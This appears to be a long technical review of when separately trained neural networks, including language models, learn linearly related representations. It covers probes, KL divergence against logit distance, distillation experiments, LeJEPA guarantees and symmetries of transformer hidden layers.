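The general definition allows more than two answers. Let Γ be a subspace of G that contains the unembedding differences between the possible answers. The model linearly represents q on Γ if there are a matrix A_q and a vector a_q such that

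P_Γ f(s + q) = P_Γ (A_q f(s) + a_q), for every text s.

Let Γ_q be the subspace we get by applying A_qᵀ to Γ. It contains the directions of f(s) that the formula uses. In the English example, Γ is the line through g(yes) − g(no), and Γ_q is the line through w.

Some queries satisfy the definition trivially. If q is "Whatever follows, reply with 42" and the model does so, the answer doesn't depend on s, so A_q can be zero.

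### Properties that hold in all models or none

The all-or-none theorem requires Γ to lie inside N and Γ_q to lie inside M. In other words, the differences between the answers and the directions the formula reads from the text must both belong to the part of the representation that affects predictions. Under these conditions, if one model linearly represents q, every model with the same predictions also does, on the corresponding subspace.

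In the equation for the English probe, the left-hand side is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so it is the same in both models. On the right-hand side, w lies in M, so w·f(s) depends only on P_M f(s), which is a linear function of P_M′ f′(s) by the theorem for any two widths. The second model therefore has a vector w′ with w′·f′(s) = w·f(s) for every text s.

Every vector in M is the projection onto F of some combination of unembedding differences, so its dot product with f(s) is a weighted sum of log-ratios between the probabilities of possible next tokens after s. The condition on w therefore means that the probe's output can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities. This is plausible for the English probe, since a model that has just read English text will usually give English words higher probability than French ones.

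Marconato and colleagues derive two more specific properties from relational linearity, and both are shared under the same conditions:

- Linear probing: a probe like the one for English, but for a chosen set of any number of answers.
- Linear subspaces: a direction between two unembeddings, say from "other language" to "English", has a dot product with f(s) that matches the log-ratio of "yes" to "no" after the query, up to a constant.

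Parallelism is more fragile. Suppose the third coordinate of every embedding is zero. Let g(easy) − g(easiest) be (1, 1, 0) and g(lucky) − g(luckiest) be (2, 2, 0), which are parallel. A second model can make the same predictions with (1, 1, 5) and (2, 2, −3), which are not parallel. Only their projections onto N, the plane of the first two coordinates, must remain parallel.

Yet researchers often find parallel differences in plots of the full representations, a pattern that equal predictions alone don't explain. These plots usually show the directions of greatest variance, and Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions outside M and N would dominate the plots. They infer that the distortions are small in such models, either because the chosen width happens to satisfy the diversity condition or because the architecture or the training algorithm favours some of the equivalent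 models over others.

### Testing relational linearity

The theorem gives the conditions under which models share the property, but it doesn't show whether real models have it. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They used four sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 sentences and asked each model about a sentence's language, its tense, whether it was subjective, and whether it was true. They then trained a linear probe to predict the probabilities of the model's answers from its representation of the sentence alone, and tested the probe on the held-out 20% of sentences.

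At the middle layers, the probes predicted the models' most likely answers well for tense and truth, with F1 scores of at least 0.90 in both models (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). For language, the score was 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. For subjectivity, it was 0.88 in Llama and 0.50 in Gemma, where the probe did no better than one trained on shuffled representations. Gemma gave almost the same answer to every sentence in the subjectivity set, so there was little variation for a probe to predict.

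These results make relational linearity credible for some queries, though the experiment departs from the definition by putting the question in an instruction before the sentence instead of after it. The scores above come from middle layers, while the theorem concerns the last layer, where the match between the probabilities was often worse. The difference between Llama and Gemma on language is not evidence against the theorem, because the two models do not make the same predictions. Llama identified the language much more reliably, with an F1 score of 0.97 against Gemma's 0.59.

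### How far the theorem reaches

Training may not make two models' predictions equal. It would if both models could represent the true distribution of text and training found the best solution for each, because both would then match that distribution. But Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why a model may be unable to represent it. A fixed width limits which distributions a model can represent. Softmax also gives every token a positive probability after every text, whereas some sequences presumably never occur in the true distribution, so no model of this kind can match it exactly.

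If two models satisfy the diversity condition, their effective complexities equal their widths. Models that make exactly the same predictions must have equal effective complexities, so two such models with different widths cannot do so. For the theorem to apply to models with widths of 768 and 1,024, at least 256 of the larger model's dimensions would need to have no effect on its output. GPT-2 has only about a dozen weak directions. For real language models of different widths, the theorem can therefore hold only approximately.

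The proof also assumes a shared vocabulary. The algebra extends to the tokens that two vocabularies have in common, provided both models give those tokens the same relative probabilities after every text. But this is a strong assumption. If one tokenizer has a single token for "playing" and the other splits it into "play" and "ing", the token "play" has a different probability in the two models even if both models give every text the same probability.

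### Probes on ignored directions

A probe can be perfectly accurate on a direction that the output ignores. In the three-dimensional example, suppose that c is positive for texts with British spelling and negative for texts with American spelling. A probe that reads the third coordinate then classifies every text correctly in model 1. Model 2 stores c² instead, so x₁ and x₂ have the same embedding there and no probe can tell them apart. High accuracy on labelled texts therefore doesn't show that a last-layer probe has a counterpart in another model with the same predictions. Steering would reveal that the output ignores this direction, because adding a vector along the third coordinate at the last layer changes no prediction.

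For a classifier with few labels whose embeddings span the whole space, one can check a probe by projecting its direction onto G and measuring how much remains. In a language model with 50,000 tokens, G is normally the whole space, so almost every probe passes this check. A more useful check is how strongly the logits depend on the probe's direction. If they depend on it 100 times less than on a typical direction, two models' embeddings can differ 100 times as much along it for the same difference in logits. The other model is then guaranteed to have a counterpart to the probe only if the two models' predictions agree very precisely.

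## When predictions are only nearly equal

The last-layer theorem requires two models to give exactly the same probabilities, and separately trained models never do. This matters little if the linear relation weakens gradually as the predictions diverge. Whether it does depends on how one measures the difference between the predictions, and a small difference under the most common measure does not guarantee a nearly linear relation.

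### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

For one input x, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions p and p′ of two models is

KL = Σ p(y | x) · log( p(y | x) / p′(y | x) ),

where the sum runs over all labels y. Nielsen and colleagues average this over the inputs. The result is zero if the models agree on every label and positive otherwise.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the average of −log p(correct label | x). If we draw the labels at random from model 1's predictions, the KL divergence is the amount by which model 2's loss on those labels exceeds model 1's.

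The KL divergence weights each label's log-ratio between the two models by the label's probability under model 1. If model 1 gives a label a probability of one in a million and model 2 gives it one in a trillion, the log-ratio is about 13.8, but it adds only 0.000014 to the KL divergence. The proof of the linear map requires the models to agree on log-ratios of probabilities for enough labels to span the space, and it doesn't weight those labels by probability. An error of 13.8 in one of those log-ratios is therefore large, however rare the label.

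### Nearly equal predictions without a linear map

Nielsen and colleagues turn this weakness into a counterexample. A small version has four labels and a width of two. All unembeddings have length r. Each picture's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of its correct label. Model 2 is the same as model 1, except that the unembeddings of dog and car are swapped, and so are the embeddings of their pictures.

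| Label | Unembedding, model 1 | Unembedding, model 2 | Embedding of its pictures, model 1 | Embedding of its pictures, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (r, 0) | (r, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, r) | (−r, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Car | (−r, 0) | (0, r) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, −r) | (0, −r) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

For a picture of a cat, both models assign logit r to cat and 0 to truck. But dog gets 0 in model 1 and −r in model 2, while car gets −r in model 1 and 0 in model 2. At r = 3, both models give cat a probability of 91%, and the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.13. At r = 10, both give it 99.99%, and the KL divergence is 0.0005. Pictures of the other three classes give the same figures.

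The embeddings do not depend on r, and no linear map connects the two models' embeddings. The embeddings for cat and car are opposite in model 1, and a linear map would keep them opposite. In model 2 they are at right angles. Adding a constant vector to the map doesn't help, because the midpoint between cat and car coincides with the midpoint between dog and truck in model 1 but not in model 2. If all four labels are equally common, the best linear map has an R-squared of 0.5 at every r.

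The general proof follows the same steps. All unembeddings have length r, and each embedding is closer in angle to one label's unembedding than to any other. The second model rearranges the unembeddings and moves each embedding along with its label, keeping its length and its angle to that label's unembedding. If c is the length of an embedding and θ_y its angle to the unembedding of label y, the winning label w has the probability

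p(w | x) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp( c·r·(cos θ_y − cos θ_w) )),

where the sum runs over the other labels. All the exponents are negative and grow in size with r, so the probability of the winning label approaches 1 in both models. For every other label, the log-ratio between the models grows at most in proportion to r, while the label's probability shrinks exponentially. The product of the two goes to zero, and so does the KL divergence.

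The construction works for any width of at least two, as long as there are more labels than dimensions. The exact theorem also needs that many labels, so a large vocabulary doesn't rule the construction out. In the formal version, the embeddings for two labels meet at a boundary in the first model, and the second model turns one group away from the other, so no continuous function, linear or otherwise, can map the first model's embeddings to the second's.

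Nielsen and colleagues also simulated such pairs, with a width of two and the unembeddings spaced evenly around a circle. As the length of the unembeddings increased from 3 to 9 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0369 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation (CCA) between the embeddings never rose above 0.001.

### Why training on cross-entropy does not prevent it

Cross-entropy uses only the probability of the correct label. If every input in a dataset has a single label, both models in the construction can reach a loss arbitrarily close to zero. At r = 10, each model in the example has a loss of about 0.0001, so the difference between their embeddings can't be detected from the loss or the accuracy.

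Gradient descent doesn't correct the difference either. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong label's logit equals that label's probability, so training hardly moves the logits of labels to which a model already gives almost no probability. If a model classifies all its training data correctly, longer unembeddings lower the loss further. Training therefore pushes such a model towards the region where a small KL divergence constrains the embeddings least.

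The argument is weaker for language models because many texts have several plausible continuations, and a small KL divergence constrains the log-ratios between those. The plausible tokens also differ from text to text. However, most of the 50,000 tokens have negligible probability after any one text, which Nielsen and colleagues mention as a case where the problem could arise. The theorem shows that badly matched pairs exist among all possible models, but not how often training produces them.

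### A distance that also counts rare labels

Nielsen and colleagues propose a different measure, the log-likelihood variance (LLV) distance. To compute it, one chooses a reference label y₀ and finds, for every other label y, the standard deviation s(y) of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) over the inputs. The second model has its own values s′(y). The main term is

t₁ = max over y of SD[ log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y) ],

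where SD is the standard deviation over the inputs. The maximum also covers the same expression with y₀ in place of y in the two probabilities. If t₁ is small, the two models' scaled log-probabilities rise and fall together from input to input, even for the label on which they agree least. A label's probability does not affect its weight.

A second term, t₂, exchanges the roles of inputs and labels. Two more, t₃ and t₄, compare the standard deviations themselves. The full distance is

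LLV = max(t₁, t₂, λt₃, λt₄).

The last two terms ensure that the distance is zero only for equal predictions. The researchers gave these terms a weight λ of 0.00001 in their experiments. For the simulated pairs above, the LLV distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

If two models have the same width d and satisfy a slightly stronger form of the diversity condition, a small LLV distance between them guarantees similar representations. The measure of dissimilarity compares the models' lists of log-ratios, Lᵀf(x), computed from each embedding, with every entry scaled to unit variance. It is one minus the average singular value of the covariance matrix between the two models' scaled lists, and it is zero if those lists match up to a rotation. If the LLV distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity is at most 2dε, and the same bound holds for the unembeddings.

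Since the dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous once ε reaches 1/(2d). This threshold is 0.25 for a width of two and about 0.00065 for the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768. For ε to fall below the GPT-2 threshold, the two models' log-ratios would have to correlate at more than 0.999999 for every label the distance uses. Separately trained language models are unlikely to be that close.

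The bound is also pessimistic. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of a constructed model of width two, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1 even at an LLV distance of 0.25, where the bound allows it to be 1. They suspect that a tighter bound exists.

### Trained networks

To find out whether training produces such rearrangements, they trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Each was a ResNet18 whose last layer had only two dimensions, so the embeddings of each class formed a cluster in the plane. Automobile was next to truck and cat was next to dog in all ten networks, but other neighbours varied. Airplane and bird were neighbours in five networks, and in four others the frogs lay between them.

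In one pair of networks, the truck cluster lies between automobile and ship in the first network and between automobile and horse in the second. The test losses are 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is only 0.55, and the LLV distance is about 1.55.

The pair shows that two networks can perform equally well with different representations. But their predictions differ too much to show that networks with nearly equal predictions can have different representations. The KL divergence between the predictions is 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other. If the labels came from one network's predictions, the other network's loss would be more than 1.1 higher than the first network's. For comparison, guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a total loss of 2.3.

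The narrow last layer also makes rearrangements more likely. In a plane, the ten clusters lie around a circle, so each has only two neighbours. With nine or more dimensions, ten cluster centres can all be equally far apart, and a linear map can then rearrange them in any way. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be equally far apart, and a linear map cannot rearrange them in every way.

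A second experiment varied the size of the network. The inputs were points in a plane, and each point's label depended on which slice of a circle it fell in, with opposite slices sharing a label. The networks had hidden layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, with 20 random starts for each size, and again a two-dimensional last layer. The researchers kept only networks above 90% accuracy. For six classes, this left 16 of the 20 smallest networks and all 20 of the largest.

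As the hidden layers grew wider, the LLV distance between networks fell on average and varied less, and their representations became more similar. Smaller distances went with more similar representations even where the bound was vacuous. Unlike the CIFAR-10 experiment by Roeder and colleagues, this one measured how much the networks' predictions differed, but it does not show whether width matters in itself or only because wider networks fit the data better.

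### The distance between logits

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace the LLV distance with something simpler. For each input, one subtracts the mean logit from all the logits, which doesn't change the predictions. Call the resulting list u(x) for one model and u′(x) for the other. The squared logit distance Δ² is the average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖², the sum of the squared differences over all labels. For two models of width d, they prove that

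mean CCA ≥ 1 − Δ² / (d·μ),

where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they can vary.

In the example with four labels, Δ² is 2r². It rises from 18 at r = 3 to 200 at r = 10, while the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.0005. The variance μ is r², so the bound on the mean CCA is 0 at every r, although the true value is 0.5.

The same paper shows how far a small KL divergence can go towards a small logit distance. If both models give every label a probability of at least τ after every input, and τ is below 1/3, then

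Δ² ≤ (4·log(τ)² / τ) · KL.

The assumption rules out the counterexample, in which the smallest probabilities go to zero, but the resulting bound is weak. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least about 23 million. The KL divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 to guarantee a Δ² below 1. Real models give many tokens far smaller probabilities, which makes the factor even larger. A better proof would not help much, since Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ is the best possible up to logarithmic terms.

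The logit distance also limits how much a probe can lose between two models. Let G be the matrix whose columns are model 1's unembeddings after subtracting their mean, so that u(x) = Gᵀf(x). Any probe direction w in the span of these columns can be written as w = Ga for some list of weights a, with one weight per label. Applying the same weights to model 2's unembeddings gives a probe w′ = G′a, and the scores of the two probes differ by

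w·f(x) − w′·f′(x) = a·(u(x) − u′(x)).

The average squared difference is therefore at most ‖a‖²Δ². This is the basis for a theorem in the 2026 paper, which bounds the error of the best linear probe in the second model by half of Δ² times a factor that depends on these weights. Constructing w′ requires no labelled texts or fitted map, and it works for models of different widths as long as they share a vocabulary. If the logits hardly depend on the direction w, the weights in a must be large, which weakens the guarantee.

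### Students that copy a teacher's predictions

Nielsen and colleagues tested the logit distance with distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. They trained some students to minimize the KL divergence from the teacher, and others to minimize the absolute or squared differences between the logits. One experiment used pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as a crest colour. The teachers learned both the classes and the attributes in a ten-dimensional embedding. The students were trained only on the teacher's predictions for the classes. The table shows averages over 25 students of each kind.

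| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of linear probes for attributes | Mean CCA with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Random guessing would identify about 3% of the attributes, so the students trained on KL divergence lost nearly all the information about them, although they classified the birds slightly better than the teacher did. The other students could recover this information because the teacher's logits for unlikely classes depend on the whole embedding, including the part that encodes the attribute.

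The comparison is not a clean test of the counterexample, because the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize that divergence. The experiment shows that matching logits is a better way to copy a representation, but it does not show that two students equally close to the teacher in KL divergence can differ this much.

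Matching logits also worked less well on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where the embeddings had 50 dimensions. The mean CCA was about 0.77 for the students trained on logits and 0.52 for those trained on KL divergence.

None of these experiments used language models. Other studies have found clear linear similarity after ordinary cross-entropy training, for example in the last layers of GPT-2. A small KL divergence cannot guarantee this similarity, so something else must contribute. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the early phase of training may be one factor.

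### Objectives with a gentler guarantee

Some training objectives have an approximate guarantee that weakens gradually. LeJEPA, for example, trains an encoder without labels to give similar embeddings to two related views of the same thing, such as nearby frames of a video. To stop the encoder from giving every input the same embedding, it also pushes the distribution of embeddings towards a standard Gaussian, which has unit variance in every dimension and no correlations between dimensions.

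Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study this method in an idealized world. Hidden variables z with a standard Gaussian distribution generate each observation through an unknown and possibly very nonlinear process. The second view comes from the hidden variables

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where η is independent Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Write h(z) for the embedding that the encoder finally gives to an observation generated from z. The loss is the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖².

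Suppose that the loss exceeds its minimum by δ, and that the covariance matrix of the embeddings differs from the identity matrix by at most ε (the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries). With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), there is a rotation Q, possibly with a reflection, such that

average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

For example, if ρ is 0.9 and δ and ε are both 0.01, the error is at most about 0.06. Ten hidden variables have a total variance of 10, so the encoder recovers them with an error of at most about 0.6% of that variance. When δ and ε are small, halving both roughly halves the bound.

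Two encoders that satisfy the bound are each close to a rotation of the same z, so they are also close to each other up to a rotation. The average squared error of the best rotation between them is at most four times the bound for one encoder, or about 0.24 in the example.

The guarantee weakens gradually because every nonlinear part of the embedding raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues split each coordinate of h into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has a correlation of ρ between the two views, the quadratic part ρ², and the cubic part ρ³. Moving a variance of v from the linear part to nonlinear parts therefore raises the loss by at least 2v(ρ − ρ²), which gives the denominator of D. In a softmax classifier, by contrast, a large change to the embeddings can leave the loss almost unchanged if it affects only the logits of improbable labels.

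This result depends on strong assumptions:

- The hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, and each changes between the views by the same linear rule with added noise.
- The embeddings have mean zero and nearly the right covariance, which fixes their scale in every direction.
- The embedding has exactly as many dimensions as there are hidden variables.

The bound is also hard to apply to real data. The minimum loss depends on ρ, which describes unobserved variables, so δ cannot be determined from the loss alone.

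The Gaussian assumption is not essential in every setting. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, prove a similar result for hidden variables on curved surfaces such as spheres, provided that the embeddings have exactly the same distribution as the hidden variables. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ, some linear map of the hidden variables matches the embeddings with an average squared error of at most

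δ / (2(ρ − ρ₂)),

where ρ₂ is the correlation between the views for the most persistent nonlinear function. A larger gap between ρ and ρ₂ makes nonlinear embeddings more costly and the bound tighter. In the Gaussian case, ρ₂ is ρ². On an ordinary sphere it is ρ³. With ρ at 0.9, the gap grows from 0.09 to 0.171, which nearly halves the bound.

### What to measure in place of loss or accuracy

For classifiers and language models, equal accuracy and equal loss do not show that two models agree on individual inputs. A small KL divergence shows that they agree on the likely labels. To use the theorem for approximate predictions, one has to compare all the logits from both models on the same held-out inputs. An interface that returns only the probabilities of the top few tokens is not enough, because the models may disagree on the other tokens.

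Δ² should be compared with how much the logits vary, and the bound on CCA uses their weakest direction for this. GPT-2 has about a dozen directions that hardly affect the logits, so μ is close to zero and the bound is vacuous for the embedding as a whole, even for two models that agree closely. It is more useful to check only the direction of interest. For a probe, this means computing the weights a and comparing ‖a‖²Δ² with the variance of the probe's scores. One can also avoid the worst-case bound by measuring the difference between the scores of w and w′ directly.

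Two models can have a large logit distance even when their embeddings are linearly related. For example, doubling the length of a model's unembeddings doubles its logits and makes its predictions more confident, but leaves its embeddings unchanged. It therefore makes sense to rescale one model's logits by the constant that brings them closest to the other's before computing Δ². This rescaling doesn't change the embeddings either, so the bound on CCA still applies.

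Noise in the logits is harder to remove. Training does little to make the logits of very unlikely tokens precise, and Nielsen and colleagues warn that a student model trained to match them may copy meaningless detail. These tokens could also account for most of a large logit distance between two good language models.

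## What can be said of hidden layers

Probes, steering directions and sparse autoencoders are usually applied to a model's middle layers. The linear identifiability theorem doesn't cover those layers, because further nonlinear layers separate them from the scores.

A network's output can be written as R(h(x)), where h(x) is the hidden representation of an input x and R is the rest of the network. For any invertible function T, a second network could store T(h(x)) instead and give the same output for every input, provided its later layers undo T before applying R. How much two such hidden layers can differ depends on which functions T the later layers can undo.

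### Changes that the next layer can undo

In a linear network, which has no activation functions, a matrix W₁ turns the input into the hidden representation h, and a matrix W₂ turns h into the output. As at the last layer, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged for any invertible matrix Q.

Most networks apply an activation function to each neuron between the matrices, and this removes most of the freedom. ReLU, for example, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1) and (−1, 2) into (0, 2). If we flip the sign of the second neuron before the ReLU, both inputs become (0, 0). No matrix turns (0, 0) into two different vectors, so the next layer can't compensate. It can compensate if we swap the two neurons, or if we triple one of them before the ReLU, because its output then triples too.

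Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out these changes for several activation functions. They define the intertwiner group of an activation function σ as the set of invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

| Activation function | Changes that the next layer can undo exactly |
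|---|---|
| None (linear network) | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | Reordering the neurons and scaling each by a positive number |
| Sigmoid, GELU | Reordering the neurons |
| Powers such as x² | Reordering the neurons and scaling each by any nonzero number |

To check this in practice, they transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

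The ReLU symmetries also bear on whether single neurons are meaningful. Godfrey and colleagues counted how many neurons of a ResNet-50 matched a human-labelled concept, and found that the count fell when they rotated the representation. In a version without the ReLU at the measured layer, rotation did not lower the count, but far fewer neurons matched a concept to begin with.

Two separately trained ReLU networks differ by more than the order and scale of their channels. Godfrey and colleagues found the best one-to-one matching of channels at four layers for 32 pairs of classifiers. Their similarity scores correspond to an average cosine between matched channels of about 0.7 at the earliest layer and 0.4 to 0.5 at the other three. A perfect match would give 1.

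### Changes that several layers can undo

The intertwiner group includes only changes that a single matrix can undo. With a few more layers, a network can also undo nonlinear changes. Suppose the hidden layer of model 1 holds (a, b) and that of model 2 holds (a, b + 2|a|). ReLU units can compute |a| as ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), so one extra layer in model 2 can subtract 2|a| and pass (a, b) to the same later layers as in model 1. Both models then give the same output for every input.

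If a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the best linear map from model 1 to model 2 reproduces model 2's first coordinate perfectly but has an R-squared of only 0.5 on the second. This fit already includes a constant vector, and the best linear map from model 2 to model 1 does no better on b. Both models use all the information in both coordinates, so projecting out ignored directions, as at the last layer, would not help.

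### The symmetries of the residual stream

Transformers have a larger set of exact symmetries than ReLU layers, because the attention and feed-forward blocks read the residual stream through matrices and add their results to it. *ARO* (2026) shows that the outputs stay the same if we rotate the stream and rotate all of these matrices to match. The rotation has to be the same at every layer, since the stream runs through all of them. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with observing that the stream therefore has no privileged set of axes.

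The symmetry stops at rotations and reflections because of normalization, the only nonlinear step on the stream itself. RMSNorm, a common version, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotations and reflections preserve but stretching one direction changes. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Because the gains act on particular coordinates, the full symmetry appears only after they are moved into the neighbouring matrices. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay in place and differ enough between coordinates, the only remaining symmetries are reorderings and sign flips. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, can be rewritten using RMSNorm and then has the same rotation symmetry.

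These symmetries show that rotated copies of a model exist, but not that two training runs produce them. Sweeney confirmed that applying the exact symmetries changes the logits of seven models by no more than about 0.0001. But when he fitted a reordering with sign flips between separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, its R-squared on held-out data was below zero. Only 0.5–3.1% of the coordinates had a stable counterpart.

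Rotations work much better. The post *Features of SAEs are universal* compares training runs of the language model Pythia that have different random seeds. It fits a rotation from one run to another at each of several layers, then applies a sparse autoencoder from the second run to the rotated vectors. The autoencoder explains 85–99% of their variance, with the best results in the middle layers. A theorem that predicted this result would have to rule out nonlinear changes like the one with 2|a|.

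### A theorem for hidden layers

Nelson and colleagues rule them out by limiting how much the later layers can distort distances. Under their definition, hidden representations are ε-nearly identifiable up to a class of transformations if, for any two networks that reach the lowest possible expected loss, some transformation in the class brings h(x) and h′(x) within a distance ε of each other for practically every input x. This distance is a worst case over inputs, whereas R-squared is an average.

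The theorem requires that all networks with the lowest loss give the same outputs. This holds, for example, if they minimize squared error and are flexible enough to learn the average target for each input. The other assumptions concern the hidden layer and what follows it:

- R is smooth and never gives two different representations the same output.
- R changes the distance between nearby representations by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. This is the bi-Lipschitz condition. If L is 0, R preserves distances exactly, and if L is 0.1, it stretches them by at most 10%.
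- The set of representations is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Under these assumptions, the hidden layers of any two such networks agree up to a rigid transformation, with

ε = c · √(2L + L²) · diam.

Here diam is the largest distance between any two representations in one model, and c is a constant that depends only on the number of hidden dimensions.

The proof follows a path from a representation in model 1 forward through R to the output, then back through the inverse of R′ to the hidden layer of model 2. Because the outputs are equal, this path takes h(x) to h′(x). Each half changes distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the whole path changes them by at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Convexity extends this bound from nearby points to distant ones, since one can cut the line between them into short steps. No distance then changes by more than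 (2L + L²) · diam. A theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä shows that a map which nearly preserves all distances is close to a rigid map, which preserves them exactly.

In the example with 2|a|, suppose that the later layers of model 1 preserve distances exactly. The later layers of model 2 must also undo the change, which stretches some distances by a factor of 2.4 and shrinks others by the same factor. An L well below 1.4 would exclude this pair.

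### How strong the guarantee is

ε goes to zero as L does, but the bound is useful only when L is very small. Nelson and colleagues calculate that c is about 18.8 in three dimensions and no smaller in higher dimensions. With an L of 0.01, ε is then about 2.7 times the diameter. This bound is vacuous, because two representations of about that diameter cannot be much more than two diameters apart once one has been shifted to agree with the other on one input. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the diameter, R would have to preserve distances to within about 0.0014%.

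L is also hard to determine. It describes the worst case over all representations and all directions, and a large model has thousands of directions at every point. Sampling points and directions shows only that L is at least as large as the worst distortion in the sample. Nelson and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They argue that weight decay, normalization and residual connections push networks towards preserving distances, which makes a small L more plausible but doesn't prove that L is small.

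Some networks cannot satisfy the condition. A classifier with ten labels has nine independent logit differences. If its hidden representations fill more than nine dimensions, R must map some distinct representations to the same output.

For language models, Nelson and colleagues treat the last-layer embedding as the output and infer that earlier layers are nearly identifiable up to rigid transformations. This conclusion seems too strong, because equal predictions fix the last layer only up to an invertible matrix A. The map from one model's hidden layer to the other's passes through A, which may stretch some directions far more than others. Under the paper's assumptions, one can expect a nearly linear match, which is rigid only if A is.

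Because a transformer's middle and last layers have the same width, the geometric theorem from the proof applies to R itself. A very small L would then mean that the later layers do little more than rotate and shift the representation. This may be roughly true of the last layer or two, but it is unlikely halfway through a model, where the remaining layers still do much of the computation. An autoencoder is different because its decoder goes from a few dimensions to many, so it can bend a flat sheet into a curved surface without changing distances along the surface, as rolling up a sheet of paper does.

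### Autoencoders with controlled distortion

Nelson and colleagues tested the theorem on autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. They trained pairs of autoencoders with two-dimensional hidden layers on the handwritten digits of MNIST. All weight matrices preserved lengths, so only the activation function could distort distances. This function was a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a constant α. The network is linear at α = 1 and an ordinary ReLU network at α = 0. Between these values, the three-layer decoder distorts distances by a factor of at most 1/α³, which is 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5.

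There were ten pairs for each of six values of α, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 60 pairs because of poor reconstruction. They estimated the distortion from 1,000 representations and ten random directions at each. As the distortion fell, the error of the best rigid transformation between the two hidden layers approached zero. A curve proportional to √(L + L²), plus a constant, described the trend. Autoencoders trained on a single digit gave similar results.

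This supports the direction of the effect, but a larger α also makes the network more nearly linear as it reduces the distortion, and two nearly linear networks should have nearly linearly related hidden layers regardless of the distortion. Testing a decoder that is strongly nonlinear but preserves distances would separate the two explanations.

### Pretrained models

Nelson and colleagues also compared four pairs of pretrained models, including two pairs of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images. They fitted three kinds of map to each pair. The permutation only reorders the coordinates and flips their signs. The rigid map may also rescale the whole representation, and the linear map is an unrestricted regression. The table gives the average distance between the mapped and actual representations, divided by the largest distance between any two representations.

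| Pair | Permutation | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two training runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, timm and original versions | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| CheXpert masked autoencoders, small and base | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 classifiers, two training runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of GPT-class models as excellent, but the Pythia pair's linear error is more than three times that of the first pair of masked autoencoders. Only the ResNet pair has a higher error.

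The pattern across columns doesn't fit the theory well either. The theory predicts that language models match up to a linear map and masked autoencoders up to a rigid one, so switching from a rigid to a linear map should reduce the error mainly for the language models. But the switch reduces it by 13% for Pythia and by 67% and 54% for the masked autoencoders.

Whether 0.131 is a small error depends on how spread out the representations are. It would correspond to an R-squared of about 0.97 if all of them were equally far apart, but about 0.7 if a few outliers made the largest distance three times the typical one. The researchers also fitted and scored the maps on the same data, which favours the linear map because it has the most adjustable entries.

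The Pythia and ResNet rows use the last representation before the output matrix, a case the older theorem already covers. The masked autoencoder rows use representations that feed into a nonlinear decoder, but no row tests a middle layer of a language model.

### Equal functions with different hidden layers

If the later layers can distort distances, something other than the outputs has to make hidden layers agree. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied what this could be in linear networks with one hidden layer, which are simple enough that one can describe every solution with the lowest training error.

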